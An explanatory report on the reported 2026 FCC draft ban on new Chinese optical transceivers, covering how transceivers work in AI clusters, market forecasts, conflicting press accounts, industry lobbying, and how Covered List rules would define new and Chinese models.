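# The planned US ban on Chinese optical transceivers in data centers: equipment, suppliers and replacement costs

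## What is an optical transceiver, and why does an AI data center need so many?

In August 2026, Reuters reported that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve most electronic devices before they can be sold in the country, was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese optical transceivers. Officials hoped to publish the rule before the end of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *How optical interconnects and silicon photonics emerged as AI's next hot commodity*. Microsoft has lobbied against the proposed ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear*.

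An optical transceiver, also called an optical module, is a metal stick roughly the size of a pack of chewing gum. It plugs into a port on a server or network switch, converts the machine's electrical signals into light for a fiber cable, and converts incoming light back into electrical signals. Phone companies used to be the main buyers. Data centers accounted for 44% of world spending on optical links in 2021 and about 71% in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Frost & Sullivan in the *Industry Overview* of a draft Hong Kong share prospectus. Frost & Sullivan attributes the shift to AI.

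### From one chip to another

AI companies train a large model on thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs) at once. Each GPU does part of the calculation and has to exchange results with the others many times a second. In the GB200 system from NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, a rack holds 72 GPUs in 18 trays of four (NVIDIA, 2025). Data travels between GPUs in the same rack over copper, but takes a longer route to GPUs in other racks.

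The data goes first from the GPU to a network card in the same tray. Each GPU has its own card, which sends 400 gigabits (billion bits) a second. The card passes the data as an electrical signal to a transceiver in a port at the front of the rack, a few centimeters away, and the transceiver sends it down a fiber as flickering light. At the far end, perhaps 50 meters away, a second transceiver turns the light back into an electrical signal. This transceiver sits in a port of a switch, the machine that directs traffic, and the switch's chip reads the address and picks the port for the next leg. Unless the destination is connected to the same switch, the data then goes through another transceiver and fiber to a switch higher up. Big clusters have three layers of switches (leaf, spine and core), so a message between distant racks can cross six fibers, three up and three down, with a transceiver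 at both ends of each.

Copper cables are simpler than optical links, but they can't carry fast signals far. An electrical signal weakens as it travels along a wire, and the faster it changes, the sooner it fades. Wires packed close together also pick up each other's signals. Engineers split a link into parallel lanes to keep the speed of each one down, but each lane now runs at 100 or 200 gigabits a second. Near 200, a plain copper cable becomes impractical beyond a meter or two, according to Tom's Hardware. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, sets the limit at one or two racks. Copper cables with signal-boosting chips at each end reach somewhat further but use power. Corning's *How to Build a Multi-POD Cluster with a Leaf-Spine-Core Architecture* (2026), a cabling guide for GB200 clusters, describes fiber runs of up to 500 meters between the upper switch layers.

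Inside a rack, though, copper is still preferred. NVIDIA connects the 72 GPUs of a GB200 rack with 5,184 copper cables, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2024 that optical parts for the same job would have used 20 kilowatts. A whole rack draws about 150 kilowatts. The copper replaces no transceivers between racks, where there is still one optical port for every GPU. *Nvidia's Optical Boogeyman* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) makes this point in response to investors who feared that AI clusters would need fewer transceivers.

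### Inside the module

The electrical signal from the network card first reaches the digital signal processor (DSP). Crossing the circuit board and a connector distorts the signal, so the DSP cleans it up and re-encodes it for transmission as light. Most current modules use a code called PAM4, in which each pulse has one of four brightness levels and so carries two bits. A 100-gigabit lane therefore needs about 50 billion pulses a second. Few companies can design a chip that fast. The large Chinese module makers buy theirs from Broadcom and Marvell, which Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) calls an American duopoly.

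Next, the laser supplies a steady beam, and the modulator varies its brightness to match the code. For short links, a manufacturer can leave out the modulator and directly vary the current through a cheap laser called a VCSEL. For longer links, the laser and modulator often share one chip, called an electro-absorption modulated laser (EML). It is made of indium phosphide, the semiconductor used in most high-speed communication lasers. Alternatively, the manufacturer can etch the modulators into silicon and feed several of them from one plain indium phosphide laser, an approach called silicon photonics. Buyers spent $16.2 billion on data-center optical links in 2025, of which $6.5 billion went to silicon photonics, $5.0 billion to EML products and $4.7 billion to VCSEL products, according to Frost & Sullivan figures in the *Industry Overview*.

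Indium phosphide lasers are hard to make and currently in short supply. The average price of a 100-gigabit EML fell from 68.6 yuan in 2021 to 48.2 yuan in 2023, then shortages pushed it back up to 58.0 yuan (about $8) by 2025, according to the *Industry Overview* in a Chinese transceiver maker's draft prospectus. An 800G module that uses these lasers needs eight of them. The shortage seems to have continued into 2026, judging by the headline of KrASIA's *AI demand strains supplies of lasers, fiber, and other optical tech*.

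When the transceiver receives data, a photodetector turns the incoming light into a weak current, which an amplifier and the DSP convert back into bits. Detectors that use germanium fail more often than any other optical part, according to *OCP Global Summit 2025* in the newsletter Irrational Analysis, though this is one specialist's judgment, given without failure rates.

A small controller chip runs firmware, the software stored in the module, which sets the laser's current, monitors the temperature and identifies the module to the switch. The chip is cheap and ordinary, and so is the housing, a metal shell with gold-plated contacts at one end and a fiber socket at the other. The shell carries heat away and lets a technician swap a failed module while the switch keeps running, usually in under 15 minutes.

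Manufacturers differ mainly in how well they assemble these parts. They have to align lasers, silicon, lenses and fibers so that light passes from one to the next, keep them aligned as the module heats and cools, and do this millions of times with few rejects. Counterpoint Research describes the precision as nanometer-level, while Frost & Sullivan describes it as micron-level, which is a thousand times looser. Even micron precision is demanding, because the core of a long-reach fiber is only about nine microns wide. Counterpoint attributes the advantage of China's Zhongji Innolight, the largest maker, more to these skills than to cheap labor.

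### From 400G to 3.2T

A module's name gives the amount of data it carries per second, so a 400G module carries 400 gigabits and a 1.6T module carries 1.6 terabits (1,600 gigabits). Makers increase the data rate by adding lanes (parallel data channels) or by making each lane faster. A 400G module that Panduit lists for NVIDIA systems has four lanes of 100 gigabits per second. The usual 800G module has eight such lanes, and a 1.6T module has eight lanes of 200 gigabits. An eight-lane 3.2T module would need 400 gigabits per lane.

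The money shows when each generation reaches volume. These are world sales of data-center optical links in billions of dollars, from the Frost & Sullivan data in the *Industry Overview*:

| Generation | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2028 (forecast) | 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400G and slower | 4.6 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 800G | 0.2 | 3.9 | 8.0 | 14.6 | 16.2 | 13.7 |
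| 1.6T | – | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.5 | 19.1 | 24.8 |
| 3.2T and faster | – | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 49.5 |

400G is past its peak, 800G is the main speed in 2026, and 1.6T is now arriving in quantity. TechInsights' *China Zhongji InnoLight's Dual Surge* (2026) reports that Innolight was speeding up mass production of 1.6T modules in May. A company that wants to sell shares paid for these forecasts, so the 2030 figures deserve some suspicion. The near-term totals are better supported, because another research firm, TrendForce, has similar ones. It expects the market for AI-related transceivers to grow from $16.5 billion in 2025 to $26 billion in 2026, as KrASIA reported, while Frost & Sullivan's totals are $16.2 billion and $25.9 billion. TrendForce also counted more than 20 million modules of 400G and faster in 2024 and expects over 63 million in 2026, according to Caixin Global's *China's AI Component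 Powerhouse Faces Geopolitical Reckoning* (2026).

Co-packaged optics puts the optical parts beside the switch chip, on the same base, instead of in a plug-in module, so the electrical signal travels only millimeters before it becomes light. This saves power and front-panel space, but one fault can affect a whole board and take more than a day to repair.

NVIDIA, which sells a co-packaged alternative to plug-in modules, argues in *What Networking Scales Very Large GPU Clusters Without a Transceiver Power Ceiling?* (2026) that the modules multiply cost, power draw and points of failure as clusters grow. Frost & Sullivan expects co-packaged sales of $0.4 billion in 2026 and $1.8 billion in 2027, nearly all of the $0.4 billion and $2.0 billion it forecasts for products of 3.2T and faster. The first 3.2T products will therefore probably be co-packaged, with plug-in 3.2T modules selling in volume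 around 2028. Even then, plug-in modules of all speeds would make up 85% of sales.

### Counting the modules in a cluster

A single GB200 cluster requires nearly 18,500 transceivers, according to *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026), a paper from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), an American think tank. The paper doesn't give the cluster's size, so the number is hard to use.

Two cluster sizes are consistent with a total of 18,432 transceivers. The standard GB200 clusters in NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* have 1,152, 2,304, 4,608 or 9,216 GPUs, and 4,608 GPUs with four transceivers each would need 18,432. The example cluster in the Corning guide has 16 blocks of 1,152 GPUs, or 18,432 GPUs in all, so one transceiver per GPU gives the same total. We can use the wiring to judge which is more plausible.

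NVIDIA designs the network so that no layer is a bottleneck, which means as many links between one layer and the next as there are GPUs. A cluster of 4,608 GPUs has 4,608 links from network cards to leaf switches, 4,608 from leaf to spine, and 4,608 from spine to core. (The 72 core switches in NVIDIA's table have 64 ports each, which comes to exactly 4,608.) Three links per GPU have six ends. The end at the network card has a module to itself. At the five switch ends, two links share a module, because these switches take twin-port modules that serve two 400-gigabit links each. Per GPU that makes

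1 + (5 × ½) = 3.5 modules,

or 16,128 for the cluster. The trays also connect to a separate network for storage and management. In NVIDIA's *Appendix B*, a parts list for the newer GB300 system, those connections take 432 modules for 576 GPUs, or 0.75 per GPU. With the same allowance here, the total rises to 4.25 per GPU, or 19,584.

FAI's figure falls between 16,128 and 19,584 transceivers, so its cluster very likely has 4,608 GPUs, with about four transceivers per GPU. A three-layer cluster of 18,432 GPUs would need about 64,500 modules for the compute network alone. FAI's figure could fit that larger cluster only if it excluded every module on the switches.

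The number of modules per GPU varies, depending largely on how many layers of switches the network has, how many links share a module, and whether the storage network is counted. The GB300 list has exactly four modules per GPU on the compute network, but including storage, management and outside connections brings the total to 3,588 modules for 576 GPUs, or 6.2 per GPU. LightCounting, an optics research firm, estimated about 22,000 modules for Eos, an older NVIDIA machine with 4,608 GPUs, or 4.8 per GPU, assuming every switch port has a cable in it. At the low end, Loi Nguyen of Marvell put a 32,000-GPU cluster at around 70,000 modules, or 2.2 per GPU, in Converge Digest's *Scaling Data Centers Optics to 800G, 1.6T, and Beyond* (2023).

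At four transceivers per GPU, a site with 100,000 GPUs needs 400,000 transceivers and a site with 250,000 needs a million. Only the very largest sites need two million or more, so FAI overstates the number when it writes that a typical AI data center has millions. A site would need 500,000 GPUs to use two million transceivers at four each, or about 320,000 GPUs at the fuller GB300 ratio, though Tom's Hardware does describe clusters growing into the hundreds of thousands of processors. Two million transceivers would be about 3% of the 400G-and-faster modules that TrendForce expects manufacturers to ship worldwide in 2026.

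## Which equipment would the draft ban cover?

The draft ban covers only optical transceivers, and only models that are new to the US market, according to four unnamed people who spoke to Reuters for a story of 4 August 2026. The FCC has not published any of the draft. The fullest copy of the Reuters story is Aaj News' *Trump administration plans ban on Chinese AI data center devices* (2026).

Those people said the measure would take effect on publication, which officials still hoped would happen in 2026. The officials wanted to keep Chinese firms from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting service in US data centers. The sources also stressed that the FCC could still change or shelve the measure.

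According to three of the sources, the FCC would bar all new transceiver models, Chinese or not, and then exempt many non-Chinese suppliers, as it has done with other products. The law firm Arnold & Porter predicts the same from the FCC's earlier bans in *The FCC’s Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026). It expects that adding transceivers to the Covered List, the list of equipment the FCC may not approve on security grounds, would bar even modules that American companies design and then assemble abroad. Models that the FCC has already approved would probably stay on sale, since that is how the list has worked for other products, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026).

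Within a day, POLITICO published a similar account. In *Trump’s China crackdown could target AI data center gear*, Hendel and Desrochers (2026) cited three industry officials familiar with the deliberations, who also identified the hardware as the optical transceiver. These officials sounded less certain than Reuters's sources, describing an administration still "weighing" a ban, and they were anxious about how far it would reach. Reuters didn't say where its four sources worked, so the two groups may overlap. Even so, POLITICO's account was based on its own interviews, unlike the other August accounts apart from Reuters's.

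### Where the longer lists came from

Several outlets described a much bigger ban, a mistake that Reuters' wording made easy. Its headline, as reproduced in Gulf Times' *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026), refers to "devices", and the opening sentence refers to "components". The story doesn't mention transceivers until the second sentence, and it names no other equipment that the draft would cover.

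The claim that the ban would cover switches, servers, storage and management chips seems to start with The Next Web's *US is drafting a ban on Chinese devices in data centres*. The article describes this gear as "most likely in the frame", cites only Reuters for the draft, and never mentions transceivers. Its list is a guess, though a reasonable one for someone who had read only the headline and first line of the Reuters report.

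A day later, The Next Web's *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres* (2026) had the right component but wrongly stated that the new rule "narrows a broader draft ban". Both articles are based on the same Reuters story, which was about transceivers from the start.

Leong (2026), in *Trump Admin Prepares Massive Ban On Chinese Data Center Tech*, stated as fact that the ban would cover networking equipment, servers and storage arrays as well as transceivers. He credited "sources familiar with the draft policy", but there is no sign that he spoke to any such sources. His article appeared nearly four hours after Gulf Times posted the Reuters story and contains no quotation or document of its own. Leong also thought the Commerce Department might issue the measure, whereas Reuters mentioned the department only because it had shelved an earlier measure.

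The Yeshiva World's *SECURITY CRACKDOWN* gives the longest list. It credits Reuters with a plan that could cover cooling fans, power meters, semiconductors and fiber-optic parts, even inside products assembled outside China. None of this is in the Reuters story. Reuters described efforts to remove Huawei's telecom equipment from US networks as slow, expensive and incomplete, and The Yeshiva World applied almost the same words to Chinese cooling equipment, which suggests that it garbled the Reuters story.

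Tom's Hardware's *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech*, published the same day, describes a ban on transceivers alone.

No reporting supports the longer lists. The final text, which no outlet has seen, could still include switches or servers, but there is no evidence that officials plan to add them. Some Chinese network gear is already off the market. The FCC adopted rules in 2022 that deny approval to all telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, according to its *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026).

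The definition of "transceiver" is a more serious problem. Co-packaged optics enter the country inside a larger product, so customs officers would have no separate module to stop, as 段 (2026) points out in *光被禁，雷声大雨点小？*, an article for Chinese investors. Near-packaged optics, which sit on the circuit board close to the chip, pose a similar problem. Google ordered 12 million near-packaged units in April 2026, all from Innolight and its Chinese rival Eoptolink, according to 华尔街见闻's *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？*. That article is unreliable on the FCC's rules, so its order figure needs better support. If the figure is roughly right, a definition limited to plug-in modules would miss a lot of hardware.

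It is also unclear whether the ban would cover transceiver parts. Reuters's sources talked about finished modules. TFC Optical Communication, a Chinese optical component maker, told callers on 5 August that its customers were module makers and that the news had mainly affected market sentiment, according to 华尔街见闻's *A股“易中天”集体回应美国光模块禁令*. A ban on modules alone would still let American manufacturers import Chinese lenses and other parts for their own products.

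The scope could also change after publication. The FCC put foreign-made power inverters on the Covered List on 28 July 2026. On 20 August, after the Defense Department sent a further determination, the FCC narrowed the entry to inverters that can connect to the utility grid and have, or can be fitted with, a part for remote communication, according to Arnold & Porter.

### The 3.2-terabit version

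Officials are also considering a far narrower ban. In October 2026 the bank Morgan Stanley told clients that the administration might bar only Chinese transceivers that can carry 3.2 terabits a second. Two sources then confirmed to Reuters that officials were considering this threshold (*Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech*, via AsiaOne, 2026). Manufacturers are not expected to raise production of these modules until 2028, and widespread installation is expected in 2029.

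Here is how the two versions compare, if the FCC leaves already approved models alone, as it usually does:

| Chinese equipment | Ban on all new models | Ban on 3.2T only |
|---|---|---|
| 400G, 800G and 1.6T models already approved | Allowed | Allowed |
| New 400G and 800G models | Barred | Allowed |
| New 1.6T models | Barred | Allowed |
| 3.2T plug-in modules | Barred | Barred |
| Co-packaged and near-packaged optics | Unclear | Unclear |
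| Switches, servers and storage | Not covered | Not covered |

For the next year or so, the 3.2T version would block almost nothing. In the Frost & Sullivan forecasts given earlier, products of 3.2T and faster make up 1.5% of world sales of data-center optical links in 2026. The share rises to 21% in 2028 and 56% in 2030. A 3.2T ban would therefore leave about four-fifths of the 2028 market alone, and would reach more than half of the market only around the end of the decade. (These are shares of the world market by speed. The share that Chinese companies sell to American buyers is a separate matter.)

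The two versions differ most over new models of 1.6T, the speed that Frost & Sullivan expects to sell best in 2028. Under the August version, Chinese makers could keep selling 1.6T models that were already approved, but an improved model would need a new approval and wouldn't get one. How much trade this would stop depends on how often makers change their designs and where the FCC draws the line between old and new models. Investors in China guessed in August that the real targets were 1.6T and 3.2T, with the first 1.6T modules on the boundary between old and new, according to 凤凰网's *美国拟禁止进口中国新款光模块，影响几何？* (2026).

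According to Reuters, the higher threshold has political appeal because it could avoid antagonizing either Beijing or the American cloud companies, and it would give US optical companies time to expand. It is harder to justify on security grounds. If a Chinese module can carry malware, presumably both 800G and 3.2T modules can, and operators would keep installing the slower ones through the busiest years of construction. The threshold makes more sense as a way to prevent dependence on the next generation, which was also part of the original motive. Reuters reported in August that China hawks in the administration wanted to avoid another Huawei, whose equipment was so deeply embedded that removing it was slow and costly.

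Under a 3.2T ban, operators could also keep buying slower Chinese 1.6T modules after 2028, using two to carry as much data as one 3.2T module. They would still need to be able to get compatible switches and have enough ports and power for the extra modules.

### From the Commerce Department to the FCC

After the October 2025 trade truce, the administration shelved an earlier Commerce Department plan to restrict sales of Chinese equipment for US data centers, along with a ban on China Telecom's US operations, Reuters reported in February 2026 (carried by The Standard as *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*). It also put on hold proposed bans on TP-Link routers, on the US internet business of China Unicom and China Mobile, and on Chinese electric trucks and buses. President Trump was due to meet China's president, Xi Jinping, in April. Some critics said the pause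 left US data centers exposed just as construction was surging, according to China Economic Review's *Trump pauses China tech bans ahead of Beijing trip*.

Neither account lists the equipment that the Commerce measure would have covered. "Equipment for US data centers" is broader than "optical transceivers", and memories of this plan may have influenced some of the longer lists that appeared in August.

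Separately, in October 2025, the month of the truce, the FCC asked for comments on extending its equipment bans to a larger class of foreign parts, according to an FCC press release. PolicyRisk's *FCC Proposes Rules to Block Risky Foreign Telecom Gear*, an automated summary of the notice, includes optical transceivers among those parts. The agency then barred new foreign-made drones in December 2025, consumer routers in March 2026, and robots and power inverters in July. Routers had been on the Commerce Department's shelved list, so transceivers would be at least the second item the FCC had taken up after Commerce shelved its own action.

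The reported draft is separate from a rule the FCC adopted on 22 July. That rule refuses approval to any device containing a "logic-bearing" part made by a company on the Covered List, if the device would be barred had that company made all of it. The definition of "logic-bearing" covers almost any digital electronics, and a transceiver with a DSP inside would surely meet it. David Feith and Michael Sobolik, two scholars at the Hudson Institute, had named optical transceivers in their comments as parts that an adversary could exploit. The FCC declined, for now, to extend the rule to parts from every company under a foreign adversary's control, because it had little evidence on record to support doing so. Innolight and Eoptolink are not on the Covered List, so the July rule doesn't stop their modules.

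The FCC's July rule does not show whether officials later dropped the draft ban, because the commissioners adopted the rule nearly two weeks before Reuters revealed the draft. Yet several reports in September, when the rule was taking effect, wrongly treated it as a reason for relief. Lee and Cheng (2026), in *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*, reported that the equipment had escaped restrictions. 권 (2026), in *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'*, relayed a South China Morning Post report that the FCC had left transceivers out of its final rules, and linked this to the earlier worries about an import ban. 华尔街见闻 wrote that the most feared outcome had not happened. It also said the rule took effect in October, but the correct date was 8 September, according to *FCC Changes Equipment Authorization Rules*, a briefing by the communications law firm Lerman Senter.

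### Lobbying, and where things stood in December

False reports that the ban was already in force spread quickly in China, and some investors read them on 5 August. 段 found that they distorted the news about the draft. Innolight's investor office said it had checked and the FCC had issued no such restriction. Eoptolink's investor office said the news had no authoritative source yet.

On 13 August the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a lobbying group whose members include Microsoft, Google, Amazon and NVIDIA, wrote to the FCC asking it to "refrain from adding optical transceivers" to the Covered List. ITI wanted the agency to focus on companies and products with clear ties to foreign adversaries, and objected above all to listing every foreign-made module, according to 金融界's *FCC扰动再迎积极信号！光模块“一刀切”纳入限制清单概率进一步降低* (2026). The brokers' article treats the letter as a sign that a blanket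 ban has become less likely, but a letter from the ban's opponents is weak evidence of that.

Some weeks after the August story, Microsoft and a handful of other firms also met White House officials from the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council. The FCC can't add equipment to the Covered List without a determination from national security officials, so a letter to the FCC alone would not have reached everyone involved in the decision. Reuters revealed the meeting in its November story about Microsoft, which also confirmed the 3.2T threshold.

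A week later Reuters also named Amazon, Google, Meta, Cisco and the cloud company CoreWeave as participants (carried by AsiaOne as *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying*, 2026). The executives told officials that US firms might need up to a decade to comply. They also warned that China might retaliate by cutting off exports of indium phosphide, which American manufacturers need for their own transceivers.

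John Miller, ITI's general counsel, told Reuters that a ban "really threatens to arguably grind" the data center rollout to a halt, because cloud companies have already bought AI chips that would sit idle without transceivers to connect them. This would be a strong argument against banning the modules that companies are buying now. It is weaker against the measure Reuters described, which would probably leave approved models on sale, and weaker still against a 3.2T threshold. ITI may fear that ordinary design changes would turn an approved module into a new model, or that officials would write a broader ban.

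In September a bipartisan group of lawmakers introduced a bill to keep Chinese-made transceivers out of sensitive federal government systems. Unlike the FCC draft, it would leave private data centers free to buy them. After the Microsoft story appeared, the House Select Committee on China urged the FCC to "move forward" and argued that a company on the Pentagon's 1260H list of Chinese military companies, such as Innolight, shouldn't be wiring American data centers.

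Diplomacy may have affected the timing, although Reuters did not report that it had. Xi visited Washington in September and attended a state dinner on the 24th. The FCC had published nothing on transceivers by then and still had not addressed the matter publicly when the Microsoft story appeared.

The lobbying had raised doubts about whether the measure would survive. On 18 November, three more sources told Reuters that it was moving ahead, but said the administration could still shelve it if the mood changed. Political pressure in Washington over Chinese technology had grown since the lobbying. A White House official wouldn't discuss the measure's progress, but credited the FCC's recent bans with billions of dollars in investment in US manufacturing. The sources didn't tell Reuters which version was advancing. The story again describes the measure as a ban on new models of Chinese transceivers,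 as in August, and doesn't mention the 3.2T threshold.

That was still the latest report on 5 December 2026. Officials had hoped to issue the rule by the end of the year but had not yet published it.

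## How would the ban work, and what would count as new and as Chinese?

If the rule comes, it will probably be a single new entry on the Covered List, a few lines long. The FCC already has a process for adding entries and has used it against four entire categories of foreign goods since December 2025.

### How equipment gets onto the list

Congress created the list in the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, which took effect in March 2020. At first, a listing only stopped phone companies from spending certain federal subsidies on the equipment, according to an analysis on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The Secure Equipment Act of 2021 required the FCC to stop authorizing listed equipment, and the agency wrote the rules in 2022.

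The FCC keeps the Covered List but can't choose what goes on it, as the agency acknowledges in its *Third Report and Order and Third Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (July 2026). Adding equipment requires a finding of "unacceptable risk" from Congress, the Commerce Department, a group of agencies with national security expertise, or a single security agency such as the Defense Department. For routers, the White House convened the group of agencies, according to *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Consumer Grade Routers to Covered List*, a law-firm briefing.

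The FCC's rules also require that the equipment can route or expose users' data, can let someone disrupt a network remotely, or poses an unacceptable risk in some other way. The last condition is so broad that the test is very easy to pass. According to an FCC notice (2026), the Defense Department justified listing inverters partly by arguing that a supply-chain weakness could disrupt the economy. Officials could therefore probably list transceivers because the country depends on them, even if nobody had shown that they can be used for spying.

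The FCC acts quickly once it has a finding. The finding on routers was dated 20 March 2026, and the agency listed them on 23 March. The August change to the inverter entry took one day. A staff bureau updates the list by public notice.

Listed equipment can't get a new equipment authorization, and without one nobody may import it for sale. Every applicant has to certify that its product isn't on the list. But companies may currently import up to 4,000 unauthorized units of a model for testing, and the FCC worries that they could use this allowance to import listed equipment. (At four modules per GPU, 4,000 transceivers would be enough for 1,000 GPUs.) In July the FCC proposed a limit of 40 units for listed equipment.

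Mondaq's *Firewall Up* explains that earlier approvals stay valid unless the FCC revokes them, and that the March listing didn't affect routers already in the country. But in October 2025 the FCC (2025) adopted a procedure for blocking further imports and sales of listed models it had already approved, while letting owners keep using them. It has since asked for comments on further restricting "military grade" foreign drones, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In July it also asked whether all approvals should expire, perhaps after ten years. Reuters's sources spoke only of new transceiver models, but the rules don't guarantee that models already approved would stay on sale.

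### How transceivers get approved today

A transceiver sends data as light, but its fast electronics can give off radio noise, so it falls under the FCC's rules. The agency has two approval routes. In certification, the stricter one, a private body checks the maker's test results and the product gets an FCC ID that anyone can look up. In a Supplier's Declaration of Conformity, the supplier itself declares that the product complies and files nothing with the FCC.

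The FCC doesn't specify in its July order which route transceivers take. Self-declaration seems more likely, because a module contains no radio transmitter and the FCC created that route for personal computers and their accessories.

If so, the government has no register of the transceiver models now on the market. The only proof that a module predates the ban would be the supplier's paperwork, which gives the model number and the company responsible for compliance. Chinese makers have known about the draft since August, so they could test and declare as many finished 1.6T designs as possible before the FCC publishes anything, and all of those designs might count as old.

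The FCC has proposed giving every self-declared product a public registration number and requiring full certification for every product in a category on the Covered List. Comments on these and its other July proposals closed on 21 September, according to Lerman Senter.

### Drones, routers, inverters and robots

These are the four recent listings, with the exemptions and the treatment of models that already had approval:

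| Category | Date listed | What the entry covers | Exemptions | Changes to approved models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | 22 December 2025 | All foreign-made drones and their critical components, such as flight controllers, cameras and motors | Until January 2028, drones on a Pentagon-cleared list or meeting the Buy American standard; also case-by-case approvals | Software and firmware fixes allowed until January 2029 |
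| Routers | 23 March 2026 | Foreign-made home routers | Case-by-case approvals | Software and firmware fixes allowed until January 2029; one-year waivers for some hardware changes |
| Inverters | 28 July 2026, revised 20 August | Foreign-made inverters that can work with the grid and communicate remotely | Inverters that qualify for a US manufacturing tax credit or as domestic products; also case-by-case approvals | Software and firmware fixes allowed |
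| Robots | 28 July 2026 | Foreign-made advanced robots, such as humanoids | Case-by-case approvals | Software and firmware fixes allowed |

All four entries cover products according to where companies make them. Before December 2025, entries on the list named a producer or provider, such as Huawei. *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) identifies this move from particular suppliers to whole categories as the main change in how Washington uses the list.

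*Small Agency, Big Reach* (Zhou, 2026) relays a Chinese research group's interpretation that the wider ban is diplomatically useful because it lets Washington restrict Chinese companies without naming China, then readmit everyone else through exemptions. This is not an official explanation, but it fits the general ban with exemptions that Reuters's sources expect for transceivers.

Either the Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security can grant the case-by-case exemption, called a Conditional Approval. For routers, an approval lasts 18 months. Applicants have to disclose their ownership, investors, supply chain and manufacturing, according to Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Consumer-Grade Routers Made Outside the United States*. They also have to submit a plan for moving production to the United States.

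Netgear, Adtran and Amazon received exemptions for their routers within about a month of the router ban. A similar delay for transceivers would be awkward, because American companies that assemble modules abroad would be unable to get them approved, just as Innolight would be, until their exemptions arrived. Officials could avoid this by publishing the exemptions along with the ban, but Reuters's sources gave no timetable. The think tank FDD (2026), which generally favors tougher restrictions, told the FCC that agencies' differing standards for exemptions could slow the search for secure suppliers.

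The precedents are also an imperfect guide because they concern very different markets. The router entry covers equipment intended for homes, and the FCC expressly excluded industrial and enterprise equipment. The FCC has not yet run this kind of ban on a product that a few huge companies buy by the million.

### Is a cheaper 800G module a new model?

Suppose Innolight already has approval for an 800G module and wants to replace the module's DSP with a cheaper one. Normally, a company can change its certified product without filing anything, as long as the change doesn't worsen the characteristics the company originally reported. The FCC calls this a Class I permissive change.

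A listing would take away that freedom. Innolight could keep selling the approved module, but since its October 2025 order the FCC has prohibited changes to the design, circuitry or construction of listed equipment. Under the current rules, the version with the cheaper DSP would in effect be a new model and could not be approved.

The optics research firm Cignal AI came to the same view when the Reuters story appeared, writing that revisions and cost reductions to 800G and 1.6T modules "would certainly be considered new". It expects many revisions to 1.6T modules, which are still at an early stage, and another round of cost cutting at 800G. A ban that seemed to spare existing products would therefore affect them more each year, as Chinese makers kept selling old designs while exempt competitors improved theirs. (If officials choose the 3.2-terabit threshold instead, revisions to slower modules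 won't matter.)

The FCC still lets makers of equipment in the categories it has already listed issue software and firmware updates that reduce harm to consumers, and a transceiver listing would presumably come with a similar waiver. Its exceptions for hardware changes have been narrower. In May and June 2026 it granted one-year waivers for limited changes to home routers, because parts had run short and internet providers needed the equipment. A transceiver maker that couldn't get its usual laser might make the same argument.

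In July the FCC also asked whether to allow minor hardware changes permanently. Its proposed conditions are that:

- the change reduces harm to consumers;
- one component replaces another at the same place in the device;
- the product gains no new capability or use;
- the maker sells it as an identical product;
- no foreign component replaces an American one.

A cheaper DSP might meet most of these conditions, although a Chinese DSP couldn't replace one from Broadcom or Marvell if the original counted as US-produced. The condition about consumers is the main obstacle, because saving Microsoft money doesn't obviously reduce harm to anyone. A sixth condition looks like a drafting mistake. The FCC presents the conditions as limits on changes to products it has listed by place of production, but the sixth allows changes only to products it has listed by producer. Read literally, it would exclude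 the products the conditions are meant to cover.

Giving a transceiver a new model number wouldn't by itself make it a new model, because the FCC lets a company sell an electrically identical product under another name without a new approval. Moving production might not be allowed. In an example the FCC gives, the maker of a drone approved as American-made can't later move production abroad, because the move itself counts as a modification. Moving production of an approved transceiver from a Chinese factory to a Thai one might also be a prohibited modification, though the FCC hasn't addressed that case.

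These rules on changes mostly concern certified products. If transceivers are self-declared, the maker initially decides whether a revised module is still the same model, and the FCC has no earlier filing to compare it with.

### Is an Innolight module from Thailand Chinese?

There are three obvious ways to decide whether a module is Chinese: where the maker assembles it, where its key parts come from, and who owns the maker. 段 set out these possibilities for Chinese investors in August. They give very different results for three modules that an American data center might buy:

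| Module | Place of assembly | Origin of key parts | Ownership of the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innolight module assembled in Thailand | Allowed | Depends on the chips and lasers | Barred |
| Module with a Marvell DSP and Lumentum optics, assembled in Malaysia and sold under Innolight's TeraHop brand | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |
| Innolight module that Cisco sells under its own name | Depends on the factory | Depends on the chips and lasers | Barred |

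The TeraHop and Cisco examples come from Cignal AI, which raised them as open questions.

A rule based only on final assembly would be the easiest to get around. Innolight and Eoptolink already have factories in Southeast Asia, and 段 expects they would put more of their new capacity there.

A rule based on key parts could ban an American company's module for containing a Chinese laser, yet allow many modules from Innolight and Eoptolink. Besides using American DSPs, both companies buy lasers and other optical chips from Lumentum, Coherent and Japan's Mitsubishi Electric, according to Counterpoint Research.

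The FCC would also struggle to check the parts. FDD points out that manufacturers don't have to disclose the origin of every component that has no radio function. In July the FCC proposed making applicants submit a full list of parts, with each part's producer and place of production, and estimated that this would cost up to $10,000 per hardware product. It asked whether to limit the requirement to a few critical parts, such as optical transceivers.

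The FCC currently has little information about where devices are made, as its case against the drone company Odyssey Robot shows. The agency alleges that Odyssey falsely claimed to make its drones in the United States. It came to suspect this only because Odyssey had named an American assembler, which the rules didn't require, and the assembler denied doing the work.

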